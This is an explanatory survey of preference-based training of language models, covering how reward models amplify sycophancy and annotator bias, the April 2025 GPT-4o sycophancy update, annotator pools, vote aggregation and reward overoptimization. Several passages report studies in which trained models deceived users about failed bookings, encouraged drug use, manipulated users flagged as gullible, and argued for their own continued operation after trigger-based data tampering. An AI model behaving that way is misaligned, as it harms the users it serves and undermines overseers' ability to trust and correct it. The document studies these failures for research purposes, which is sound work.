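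Best-of-N sampling follows a similar rule, but it weights each response by a power of its rank instead of by the exponentiated reward. In the example, best-of-N returns an agreeing answer whenever at least one of the N samples agrees, which happens 59% of the time with four samples and 97% with sixteen. A 51% win rate would give the same result as a 90% one because best-of-N uses only the ranking.

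In one experiment, DPO enlarged a bias in the labels. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, signed every response in a set of UltraFeedback pairs with a first name that signals a gender and a race. Sixty simulated annotators, programmed to prefer certain names, then voted on the pairs. Their preference averaged about 1.0 in log-odds, enough for a response with a favoured name to win 73% of comparisons between otherwise equal responses. The policy used favoured and unfavoured signatures equally often before DPO, but used favoured ones with probability 0.96 afterwards. The team also trained on the choices of 227 real annotators, and the policy learned their preference for longer answers.

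### Measuring the bias on mixed pairs

Real scores vary within each group, so a developer needs some way of summarising them. Only comparisons between an agreeing response and a correcting one, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs, can teach a reward model to favour one group over the other. For each mixed pair, they take the log-odds that annotators prefer the agreeing response, and then average over pairs:

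$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *y*₁ is an agreeing response and *y*₀ a correcting one, both drawn from the starting model. If the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators correctly and the data are unlimited, *B* equals the difference between the average scores of agreeing and correcting responses. If Bradley–Terry fits badly, a positive *B* guarantees a positive score difference only when *B* is large enough to outweigh the errors in the fitted probabilities.

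This bias doesn't favour any side of a debate. *B* can be positive both for a user who thinks a tax is too high and for one who thinks it is too low, so balancing a dataset politically would not remove the bias.

Counting how often agreeing responses win can give the wrong sign for the bias, because they can win most comparisons and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing responses beat a typical correction 60% of the time, while the remaining tenth are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54% of all comparisons. The log-odds of winning are about +0.41 for the ordinary ones and −4.6 for the bad ones, and the weighted average is about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreeing responses lower on average than a typical correction.

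That average determines the direction of the change only when optimisation is weak. For small *k*, e^(*kr*) is close to 1 + *kr*, so the change in share is roughly *k* times the covariance with the reward itself. As *k* grows, the exponential gives increasing weight to the highest-scoring responses, and the terrible ones have little effect. In the example just given, agreement falls only at strengths below about 0.1. At a strength of 5, it rises from 20% to 63%, almost as much as it would without the terrible responses.

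A few very high-scoring responses can also determine whether training raises or lowers agreement. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which every agreeing response scores 1, while 1% of corrections score 2 and the rest score 0. Agreement rises from 20% to 39% at a training strength of 1, but falls to 14% at a strength of 5, where the high-scoring corrections dominate. Conversely, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers can dominate even when the reward favours correction on average. A developer who checks only average scores could therefore be wrong about what heavy training will do.

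Why *B* is positive is partly an open question. Annotators may like supportive answers, as the evidence on agreement suggests, or they may share the user's mistake and choose the answer they believe is true. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes have the most effect when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. They haven't tested this, but it is a reason to be wary of ratings users give in their own conversations.

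### Tests on public reward models

The team tested how often real reward models favour agreement by taking factual questions from existing tests and adding pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others challenged one the model had already given. For each prompt they sampled 64 responses from a model instructed to support the user and 64 from the same model instructed to correct mistakes. Three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

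The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an answer, and it was similar for all three reward models, though they ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. These models are small and fairly old, but the newer ones that Fein and colleagues tested also favored users' wrong suggestions often enough to show that the problem persists.

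The 30–40% figure has weaknesses. The two sets of responses came from different instructions, so they may differ in warmth, assertiveness or length as well as in agreement, and the researchers say they did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts also contain no false belief. One published example asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

They then divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction had the higher average score, and ran best-of-N on a different language model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. Some match was to be expected, because they used the same reward model to divide the prompts and to select the best responses. But they had divided the prompts using responses written under special instructions, and the prediction still held for another model's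 ordinary answers. A PPO-trained version of that second model was also more sycophantic than it had been before the training. This can happen even if most prompts favour correction, because large increases on a minority of prompts can outweigh small decreases on the rest.

The theory assumes a reward model trained on unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. Real training falls well short of both, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a reward model trained on limited data could change the predicted effects.

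### A penalty on agreement

If the reward favours agreement too much, a developer could subtract something from the score of agreeing responses. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest deduction that keeps agreement with false beliefs from rising above its starting level:

$$\lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{k}\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

In the worked example, *m*₁/*m*₀ is 1.5⁵ and *k* is 5, so λ is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. This equals the original score gap, and removing it keeps agreement at 20%. Every agreeing response's score falls by the same amount, so training can still favour the clearer or more useful responses within each group. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is the closest of all policies that agree no more often than the starting model, measured by KL divergence from the policy that ordinary training would have produced.

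The guarantee is modest, since a model that was sycophantic at the start will stay that way. A separate λ for every prompt would also be impractical, so they suggest a single penalty that holds agreement steady on average. Agreement can still rise on some prompts and fall on others.

Knowing when to apply the penalty is harder. The developer needs a detector that recognises agreement, including agreement expressed through framing or omission, and must also know that the user's belief is false. The policy may learn to exploit whatever the detector misses, for example by endorsing a claim so gently that the detector counts the answer as neutral. Papadatos and Freedman found earlier that subtracting an agreement signal reduces sycophancy under best-of-N. Shapira and colleagues did not run their own version, so it is unknown whether the minimal penalty preserves more of the benefits of preference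 training than a cruder one.

### Bias that comes attached to better answers

Ferrara and colleagues prove that votes alone can't separate annotators' liking for a feature from its contribution to quality. If one lowers the quality credited to a feature and raises every annotator's liking for it by the same amount, the predicted votes don't change, so more votes from the same people won't resolve the ambiguity.

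Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (*Alignment Tampering*, 2026) examined a case where annotators had no preference for the feature. They fine-tuned Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer whenever a certain common phrase appeared in the prompt. One kind was accurate and safe but repeatedly used the word "AI", while the other left the word out and was unhelpful or harmful. The model then generated four responses to each of 5,120 prompts from HH-RLHF. GPT-4.1 ranked each set of four, and the best and worst became a preference pair.

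In 41% of the pairs, only the chosen response contained the word "AI", while in 0.12% only the rejected one did. But when the researchers gave GPT-4.1 pairs of similar answers that differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, it chose the one that didn't in 79% of cases.

To check the labels, they also had twenty paid participants each pick the best and worst responses for 50 prompts. The best response contained the word and the worst didn't in 36% of the usable cases, and the reverse was true in 1.3%. The human and GPT-4.1 labels therefore had nearly the same bias towards the word, even though the participants and GPT-4.1 chose the same best response only 54% of the time.

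A reward model trained on the GPT-4.1 pairs scored the version mentioning AI higher in 77% of closely matched pairs, roughly the opposite of GPT-4.1's own preference. Optimisation then enlarged the bias. The share of responses containing the word "AI" rose from 0.19 to 1.00 under both PPO and DPO, and from 0.20 to 0.60 when best-of-N went from one sample to sixteen. Only about a fifth of HH-RLHF prompts contain the phrase that triggered the behaviour, so a rate of 1.00 means the word had spread to prompts without that phrase.

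The extreme result under PPO is less surprising given that the researchers set β to 0.001, which corresponds to an optimisation strength of 1,000. At that strength, if training ran to the optimum, almost any positive score gap would lead the model to give the higher-scoring kind of response virtually every time. A developer who used a larger β, and so a heavier penalty, would expect a smaller shift.

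Two controls support Hahm and colleagues' explanation. They first varied how much better the biased answers were. When answers with the word were only slightly better, best-of-16 still raised the word's rate from 11% to 33%, but when the two kinds were of similar quality, the rate didn't rise. They then dropped the special phrase, so the model mixed good biased answers and bad unbiased ones on all prompts. The rate rose from 45% to 97%, which shows that the effect doesn't depend on a hidden signal in the prompt.

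Replacing the reward model didn't help either. Four public reward models that had never seen the biased data mostly scored answers that mentioned AI lower than matched answers that didn't. Yet best-of-N with these models still made the word more frequent, because the good answers were the ones that contained it. The covariance result predicts this, since the covariance depends on both the answers the starting model produces and the scores the reward model gives them. The same procedure also amplified nine less trivial biases, including brand promotion, sexist propaganda and arguments by the model for its own continued operation.

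The remedies they tried mostly traded bias against quality. One was to collect new preference data from the improved policy and retrain the reward model, repeating the cycle for five rounds. By the fifth, most pairs contained the word on both sides, so the reward model had less reason to favour it and the bias grew much more slowly. But the answers also improved more slowly. The team then tried three kinds of reward model that other researchers had designed to resist accidental patterns:

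| Reward model | How it tries to resist bias | Highest bias rate under PPO | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM | Discards information that doesn't help predict the labels | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| RRM | Adds pairs in which the rejected response comes from another prompt | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| WARM | Averages the weights of several reward models | about 1.0 | above 0.9 |

These methods fail because the word really does help to predict the labels in these data. A filter for irrelevant information is therefore unlikely to discard it, and several reward models trained on the same pairs will all learn the same association. On the project page for *Alignment Tampering*, the researchers conclude that developers will probably have to separate quality from the unwanted behaviour when generating responses, labelling them or optimising the policy.

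The study's main weakness is that the researchers built the starting model to show the effect. Ordinary models don't alternate between good answers with one odd habit and harmful answers without it, and Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether the problem arises naturally. They also used the biased data to train two models that had no such link between the word and quality, which is closer to ordinary conditions. The word's frequency rose from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other, a far smaller effect than the main result.

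Style and quality are sometimes naturally linked, as jargon and expertise are in the Skywork data, and such a link can be amplified even if it affects few pairs. When Hahm and colleagues mixed 5% of biased pairs into ordinary HH-RLHF data, best-of-N amplified the word about as much as it did with the full biased dataset.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case in a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI saw the problem by Sunday 27 April, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

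OpenAI published two explanations within a week. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In the second, on 2 May, it said the update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". The new signal from user ratings could favour agreeable answers and had probably increased the shift towards sycophancy.

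The covariance result helps to explain how changes that seem harmless can have this effect. Suppose the total reward is a weighted average of two signals, and agreeing answers score 0.3 lower than corrections on the main signal but 0.5 higher on user ratings. If user ratings have 30% of the weight, agreeing answers score 0.06 lower overall and training reduces sycophancy. At 45%, they score 0.06 higher and training increases it. These numbers are invented, since OpenAI published none, but the direction of training can reverse in this way without either signal changing.

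OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the small group of users who tried the update in a live comparison liked it. OpenAI followed the users' judgement and released the update. The comparison's measures included thumbs-up ratings, and a test that relies on user ratings can't expose a bias in them.

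The two accounts are limited evidence about the cause. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and has not published a version of the model trained without the ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed compared with memory or the other changes. The company promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the user numbers look good.

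### Learning which users to mislead

A model can also learn to treat users differently depending on what earns a good rating from each. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's Llama 3 8B on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, marked the best-rated as good examples and the worst-rated as bad ones, and updated the model with KTO.

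The experiments used four settings: therapy-like conversations, travel and restaurant bookings, advice about risky actions, and political questions. At first the model almost always behaved acceptably, except in some of its advice about risky actions. Within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to earn good ratings. When a booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see, the model claimed the booking had gone through. It told a recovering addict that a small dose of heroin before an important evening was a great idea.

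All the simulated users in those runs rewarded bad behaviour, which is unrealistic, so the team repeated the therapy setting with only 2% of users doing so. The model could read notes about each user, which described some as gullible and others as independent. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the gullible users while giving everyone else sensible advice. In one example, a chef admits to losing his temper with his staff and his wife. The model helps him understand his anger if the notes describe him as independent, but tells him that his staff and family are weak and to blame if they describe him as gullible.

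The covariance condition applies to each prompt separately, and the notes are part of the prompt. Ratings that favour honesty for 98% of users therefore don't protect the other 2% if the model can tell the two groups apart. Average scores on general tests won't reveal the problem either. After training in which 2% of users were susceptible, the model did no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

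Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm. Adding ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up as much as 75% of the training examples. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking setting it replaced one deception with another. The model stopped inventing successful bookings and started talking users out of wanting one, for instance by stressing how tiring it is to read subtitles at a film festival.

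All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some of them reward harmful answers, so the experiments show what training does with such ratings, not how common they are. Williams and colleagues cited the study by Wen and colleagues as support from real people, but that support has weakened since Chandna and colleagues found bugs in the study's code. How easily a model can identify susceptible users also matters, and the model had somewhat more trouble when the clues were subtler.

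Paid annotators are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about who will judge its answers. It can learn only what works on the annotators as a group, unless they are also the people chatting with it.

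## Whose preferences are collected and how disagreement is averaged

Which responses a group of annotators prefers depends on who is in the group. Few datasets include detailed figures on their annotators, but two public ones do.

### Who the annotators are

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) describes a dataset that more than 13,000 volunteers built by writing prompts, answering them in the role of the assistant and ranking one another's answers. Of the 270 people who answered a survey about the annotators, 89.1% identified as male, and the median age was 26. The project announced the survey on its chat server, so the results mostly describe active volunteers. Their preferences also had the most influence, because a small number of heavy contributors supplied a large part of the data.

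Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) deliberately sought a broader pool of raters for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruiting 1,500 paid participants born in 75 countries. They included samples from the UK and the US that roughly matched the census by age, ethnicity and gender, and they linked every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. Even so, the participants were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all of them spoke English.

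*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares how OpenAI and Anthropic chose annotators in two early papers. For InstructGPT, OpenAI looked for people who agreed with its own researchers, with 75% agreement as a soft cut-off, and wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences". For HH-RLHF, Anthropic chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and let them decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

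Overall disclosure has stayed poor since then. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers on 100 indicators, including whether they disclose the wages they pay for data labour. Ten developers averaged 37 points in October 2023. The average in December 2025 was 40, which Stanford University (2025) called a significant decline from the year before. Stricter scoring may explain part of the decline, since Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder to satisfy. The index covers far more than annotation, so these averages don't measure how much companies disclose about their annotators.

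### How judgements vary between people and countries

PRISM's participants talked with a selection of 21 language models and rated the answers on a scale from 1 to 100. Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by how often each beat the others, then ranked them again within particular groups. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the US. A 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a Mistral model of the same size rose seven in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings also differed noticeably between random samples of 100 participants.

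People in different places also bring up different subjects, and that alone could change a ranking. But participants disagreed about the answers even when they had asked nearly the same question. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked the models whether God exists.

The researchers also simulated a developer who picks a model on the advice of a small panel. A panel of 100 American men tended to pick models that suited the US population less well than a representative panel's choices. A panel of 100 white Americans did slightly better than a representative one for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white, so a good average can hide a loss to a minority. No panel could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the time when US participants saw it alongside up to three others.

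### How much annotator identity changes a trained model

PRISM compares finished models, so it doesn't show what happens when developers train on one group's judgements instead of another's. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*. They asked 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate chatbot responses to prompts related to gender. They then used DPO to train separate models on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and white and Black participants. All participants rated responses from the same pool, and the two groups in each comparison supplied equal numbers of ratings.

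Across seven base models, training on women's ratings instead of men's lowered toxicity by 3.5 percentage points. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 4.9 points, and training on white participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 4.6 points.

The results for emotional awareness seem odd because conservative and Black participants had given the original responses higher marks for it. One possible explanation is that DPO learns from contrasts between responses, and a rater who gives nearly everything high marks supplies few of them. The study doesn't test this. Another possibility is that GPT-4o-mini, which scored the trained models, was biased, since its scores for emotional awareness may match some groups' judgments more closely than others'.

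These shifts are modest, and members of the same group often disagreed with each other. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44. A developer who knows an annotator's sex or politics can therefore predict fairly little about how that person will judge a particular response.

### What a single score does to disagreement

A reward model gives a response the same score regardless of who will read it. Suppose 60% of annotators mildly prefer response A, valuing it 1 point more than B, while 40% strongly prefer B, valuing it 5 points more than A. If each annotator votes for the response they prefer, A wins 60% of comparisons and its fitted score is about 0.41 higher than B's. Yet B is worth 1.4 points more when averaged over all annotators.

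Very different populations produce the same fitted score:

| Population | Average advantage of A | Votes for A | Fitted score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% gain 1 point from A, 40% gain 5 from B | −1.4 | 60% | 0.41 |
| 60% gain 5 points from A, 40% gain 1 from B | +2.6 | 60% | 0.41 |
| Everyone slightly prefers A and picks it 60% of the time | +0.41 | 60% | 0.41 |

The score records which option won the vote and by how much, but not how much people care. It also can't distinguish a minority with a settled view from a whole population that wavers. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, training on this score at a strength of 5 makes it give A 88% of the time.

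In practice, people choose less consistently when they care less, so their choices partly reflect how strong their preferences are. If each annotator's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model with a personal score gap, those with the mild preference choose A only 73% of the time, while those with the strong preference nearly always choose B. B then wins 56% of comparisons, which is the correct result because B has the higher average score. But nobody can choose B more than 100% of the time, however much they care. If the mild preference is worth 2 points instead of 1, A wins again with 53%, although B is still 0.8 points better on average.

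Taking a majority vote before training exaggerates the winner's lead. In the original example, a panel of three randomly chosen annotators would pick A 65% of the time, which raises the fitted gap from 0.41 to 0.61. With panels of nine, the gap is about 1.0.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a reward model learns when annotators differ in ways that the data don't record. They proved that its scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks each candidate by how often voters prefer it to the alternatives. For a response *a* from a set 𝒜 of possible responses,

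$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

where *P* is the share of all annotators who prefer *a* to *b*. The proof assumes unlimited data in which every pair of responses appears equally often.

The reason lies in the Bradley–Terry loss. At its minimum, no small change to a score can reduce it further, which requires that for every response *a*

$$\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} \sigma\big(r(a) - r(b)\big) = \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b)$$

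counting a response's comparison with itself as one half on both sides. The right side is the Borda count multiplied by the number of responses. The left side is the same increasing function of the score for every response, so a higher Borda count always means a higher score. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that DPO follows the Borda count too: it increases the probability of responses, relative to the starting model, in that order.

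With only two responses, the Borda count is a majority vote. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This makes the answers slightly better for the majority and much worse for the students who need the money.

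With three or more responses, the result also depends on which alternatives the dataset happens to contain. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of annotator:

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the first type | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Value to the second type | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5 | 4 |

If response 3 makes up 2% of the responses in the dataset and the other two are equally common, DPO favours response 2 over response 1, as the average does. At 4%, DPO favours response 1, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data of the same kind wouldn't help.

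The Borda count can also favour a compromise that nobody likes much. In another of their examples, a third of annotators want long summaries, a third want short ones and a third slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries have the highest Borda count even though their average value is the lowest. They win only 50.3% of comparisons with either alternative, so it would take heavy optimisation for this to make much difference.

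An average may not be better in every case. The Borda count tends to give less weight to extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme ones could be dangerous. They also prove that the Borda count and the average rank responses the same way when annotators' departures from the average are random in the same way for every response. The rankings can differ when a group departs from the average mainly on particular responses, as with the grants.

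A developer who wants the average preference needs some information about the annotators, because populations with different averages can produce identical votes in anonymous comparisons. Shirali and colleagues show that a developer can make an approximate correction if they know which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking annotators to compare three responses instead of two. As in voting, annotators can sometimes get more of what they want by misreporting their preferences.

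Hidden differences can also come from the instructions annotators receive. In half of HH-RLHF, annotators chose the more helpful response, and in the other half they chose the less harmful one, but when a reward model is trained on both halves, its input doesn't include which instruction applied. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer. A model trained on all the data scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25.1% of the time, compared with 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness half.

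They then trained a reward model to output a range of possible scores for each response, and ranked responses by the bottom of that range. A response that is helpful but harmful has a wide range, so it ranks low. This cut the rate to 13.4%, but accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to ordinary prompts fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

### Whether disagreement is error or information

Some disagreement is not worth keeping because it comes from factual mistakes, such as an annotator's belief that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon. A majority vote is a reasonable way to remove these mistakes.

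Coyne argues that the right way to handle disagreement among annotators depends on their role. When they stand in for the designers, as at OpenAI in 2022, any departure from the designers' view is an error. When they provide evidence about a fact, a majority is usually more reliable than an individual. But when the question is what a community finds offensive, a 60–40 split is the fact to be measured, and reducing it to a single verdict makes the data wrong. Annotators might also have some authority as representatives of the public, in which case how to combine their votes is a question of fairness that statistics can't settle.

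In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) draw on a review of 346 papers about data annotation to make a broader case for keeping disagreement. They argue that standard statistical methods wrongly treat differences of experience as error. For instance, annotators are more likely to flag hate speech when it targets their own racial group. They also point out that poorly paid workers may give the answer they think the client wants, for fear of losing income. If so, a developer who selects annotators for high agreement may be selecting for compliance. However, the review covers annotation in general and doesn't estimate how much disagreement in preference data reflects real differences of value.

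Some disagreement probably arises because annotators interpret the task differently, not because they hold different values or are careless. OpenAI's instructions for InstructGPT asked annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", and Coyne notes that they could have judged this by company policy, community standards or their own opinion. Clearer instructions would fix this kind of disagreement better than any method of counting votes.

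Ali and colleagues tested the alternatives by training on the same toxicity ratings combined in five ways:

| Ratings used for training | Reduction in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Every individual rating | 24.2 |
| The average for each response | 22.9 |
| The majority's rating | 15.8 |
| One person's rating | 14.6 |
| Only unanimous ratings | 3.9 |

They conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Training only on unanimously rated responses worked poorly, but this is weak evidence because raters disagreed about roughly 85% of the responses, so removing those left very little to train on. The comparison between averaging and majority voting is more informative. Like majority voting, averaging reduces the ratings of each response to one number, yet it did almost as well as keeping every rating. The experiment is therefore clearer evidence for letting every rating count than for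 recording who disagreed.

### Predicting individual annotators

A developer could try to predict each person's judgement instead of combining opinions, and decide afterwards how much weight to give each one. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 such algorithms on 46 English-language datasets of ratings on subjects such as hate speech and politeness. The researchers hid some of each dataset's ratings, had the algorithms predict them and compared the errors for different annotators.

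The algorithms were more accurate for people with common opinions. For each standard deviation by which an annotator's disagreement with others exceeded the average, the mean squared error rose by 0.025 of the squared range of the scale, or about 250 on a 100-point scale. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms. The number of ratings a person had supplied made no significant difference, though the researchers had expected it to.

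These models are least accurate for the people whom averaging already serves badly, which is a problem for anyone who hopes the models will protect minorities. The lower accuracy is understandable, since an algorithm with little information about a person has to rely on what others said. The study is correlational and used ratings of single texts instead of preference pairs, so the size of the effect may not carry over to reward models.

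Demographic information may not help much either. *Beyond Demographics* (2025) points out that some earlier studies found gains from adding it but never checked whether an annotator ID alone would do as well. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports that an earlier fine-tuned Llama model predicted individual ratings better than text-only models did, but not because of the demographics. That fits the low agreement Ali and colleagues found within groups.

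### When an unrepresentative pool is biased and when it leaves gaps

An unrepresentative annotator pool is a problem when the model is meant to reflect or serve people whom the pool leaves out. If the developer only wants annotators to apply its own policy, it needs people who understand the policy, whatever their background.

If a more representative group would judge the *same* pairs differently, the fault is annotator bias. Ali and colleagues measured this bias, since all their participants rated responses from one pool. Developers can correct it by having other people relabel the pairs, or by giving more weight to under-represented annotators if the data record who they are.

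If the people missing from a dataset would have asked about different topics, the dataset has missing coverage, which relabelling can't fix. In PRISM, women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more often than men, and older people asked more about elections and travel. These differences were limited, though, and most topics drew a mixed group. A dataset like OpenAssistant's can have both missing coverage and annotator bias, because the same volunteers wrote the prompts and ranked the answers.

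Reward models are usually tested on comparisons held back from training, but this test is unlikely to reveal annotator bias or missing coverage. If the held-back comparisons come from the same annotators as the training data, they carry those annotators' biases, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, and contain only the subjects those annotators thought to raise.

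## Why preference data leave unseen cases undecided

A comparison affects a reward model's training only through the difference between the scores the model gives the two responses. If a kind of response never appears in a comparison, its score never enters the loss, so the model can fit the dataset perfectly whatever score it gives that kind of response.

### A response that nobody compared

Suppose the question about the Great Wall has three possible answers. Response A corrects the user's mistake, response B goes along with it, and response C corrects it but cites a NASA study that doesn't exist. Annotators have compared A with B a few hundred times and chosen A in 60% of cases. Nobody has judged C, because the starting model writes it only once in a thousand answers. The average loss is then

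$$\mathcal{L}_R = -0.6\,\log \sigma(r_A - r_B) - 0.4\,\log \sigma(r_B - r_A)$$

This reaches its minimum of 0.673 when A scores 0.41 more than B, whatever the score of C. For the policy, though, C's score matters a great deal. With B's score set to zero, A and B equally common at the start and an optimisation strength of 5, the exact solution gives these shares:

| Score of C | Loss on the data | Share of C after training |
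|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.673 | almost 0% |
| 0 | 0.673 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 0.673 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.673 | 84% |

More comparisons of A with B would give a more precise estimate of the gap between them, but no information about C. A real reward model still gives C a score, based on the network's architecture, its pretraining and whatever features C shares with A and B. An invented citation looks much like a real one, so C could easily score above A. If an attacker added a few comparisons in which C wins, the dataset would contain no genuine comparisons involving C to outweigh them.

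DPO leaves the same gap in another form. Its loss depends on how likely A is relative to B. When β is 0.2, the best fit makes A about 7.6 times as likely as B. A policy that gives A 88% of the time and B 12% achieves this, and so does one that gives A 44%, B 6% and C 50%. *Ultra-DPO* (He, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that preference labels determine DPO's implicit reward only on the labelled pairs.

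### Measuring coverage

Researchers define coverage by comparing two probabilities. One is π(*y* | *x*), the trained policy's probability of giving response *y* to prompt *x*. The other is μ(*y* | *x*), the probability of the same response from whatever source supplied the dataset's responses, often the starting model. The data cover the policy with constant κ if

$$\max_{x,\,y}\ \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} \le \kappa$$

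A κ of 1 means that the two distributions match, and larger values mean worse coverage. If the policy gives a response that the source never gives, κ is infinite.

The ratio matters because it limits how far errors can grow. If *e*(*x*, *y*) is the reward model's error on a response, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\!\left[\frac{\pi}{\mu}\,e^2\right] \le \kappa\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu}[e^2]$$

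A reward model that is accurate on average for responses like those in its dataset can therefore have a mean squared error up to κ times as large on the trained policy's responses. In the last row of the table, C's share of answers rises from 0.1% to 84%, so κ is about 840.

The same reasoning applies to prompts. If a kind of request makes up 1% of a dataset but 10% of what users send, errors on it count ten times as much in use as in training. Editing, role play, brainstorming and planning each make up only 2–6% of the general-purpose open datasets that Djuhera and colleagues annotated.

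*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two versions of the coverage condition. Global coverage requires one κ to hold for every possible policy, while local coverage requires it only for policies within a given KL divergence of the starting model. Global coverage with a useful κ is unachievable for long responses. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, so some response has a probability of 10^−500 or less, and a policy that always gave that response would require a κ of at least 10^500. Local coverage is easier to achieve, though its κ can still grow exponentially with the divergence allowed.

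### How optimisation finds the gaps

Coverage gets worse as training proceeds. If the starting model also supplied the dataset's responses, the coverage ratio is the factor by which training multiplies each response's probability, exp(*kr*)/*Z*, where *k* is the optimisation strength. Optimising harder against a reward model therefore means using it further from its data.

Training also favours responses that the reward model overrates. If a thousand kinds of unseen response are all truly worth zero, and their scores contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the errors will average about zero but the highest score will typically be about 3.2. Strong optimisation will concentrate on that kind of response.

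Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the consequences. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on up to 90,000 of these pairs, optimised a language model against each one and tracked both scores. The learned score kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these formulas fit the gold reward well:

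$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The constants *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model's size and training data. For best-of-N, the gold reward peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, then checked its predictions for up to 60,000.

Reward models trained on more comparisons led to a higher gold reward and less decline, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't raise the gold reward at a given distance from the starting model, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

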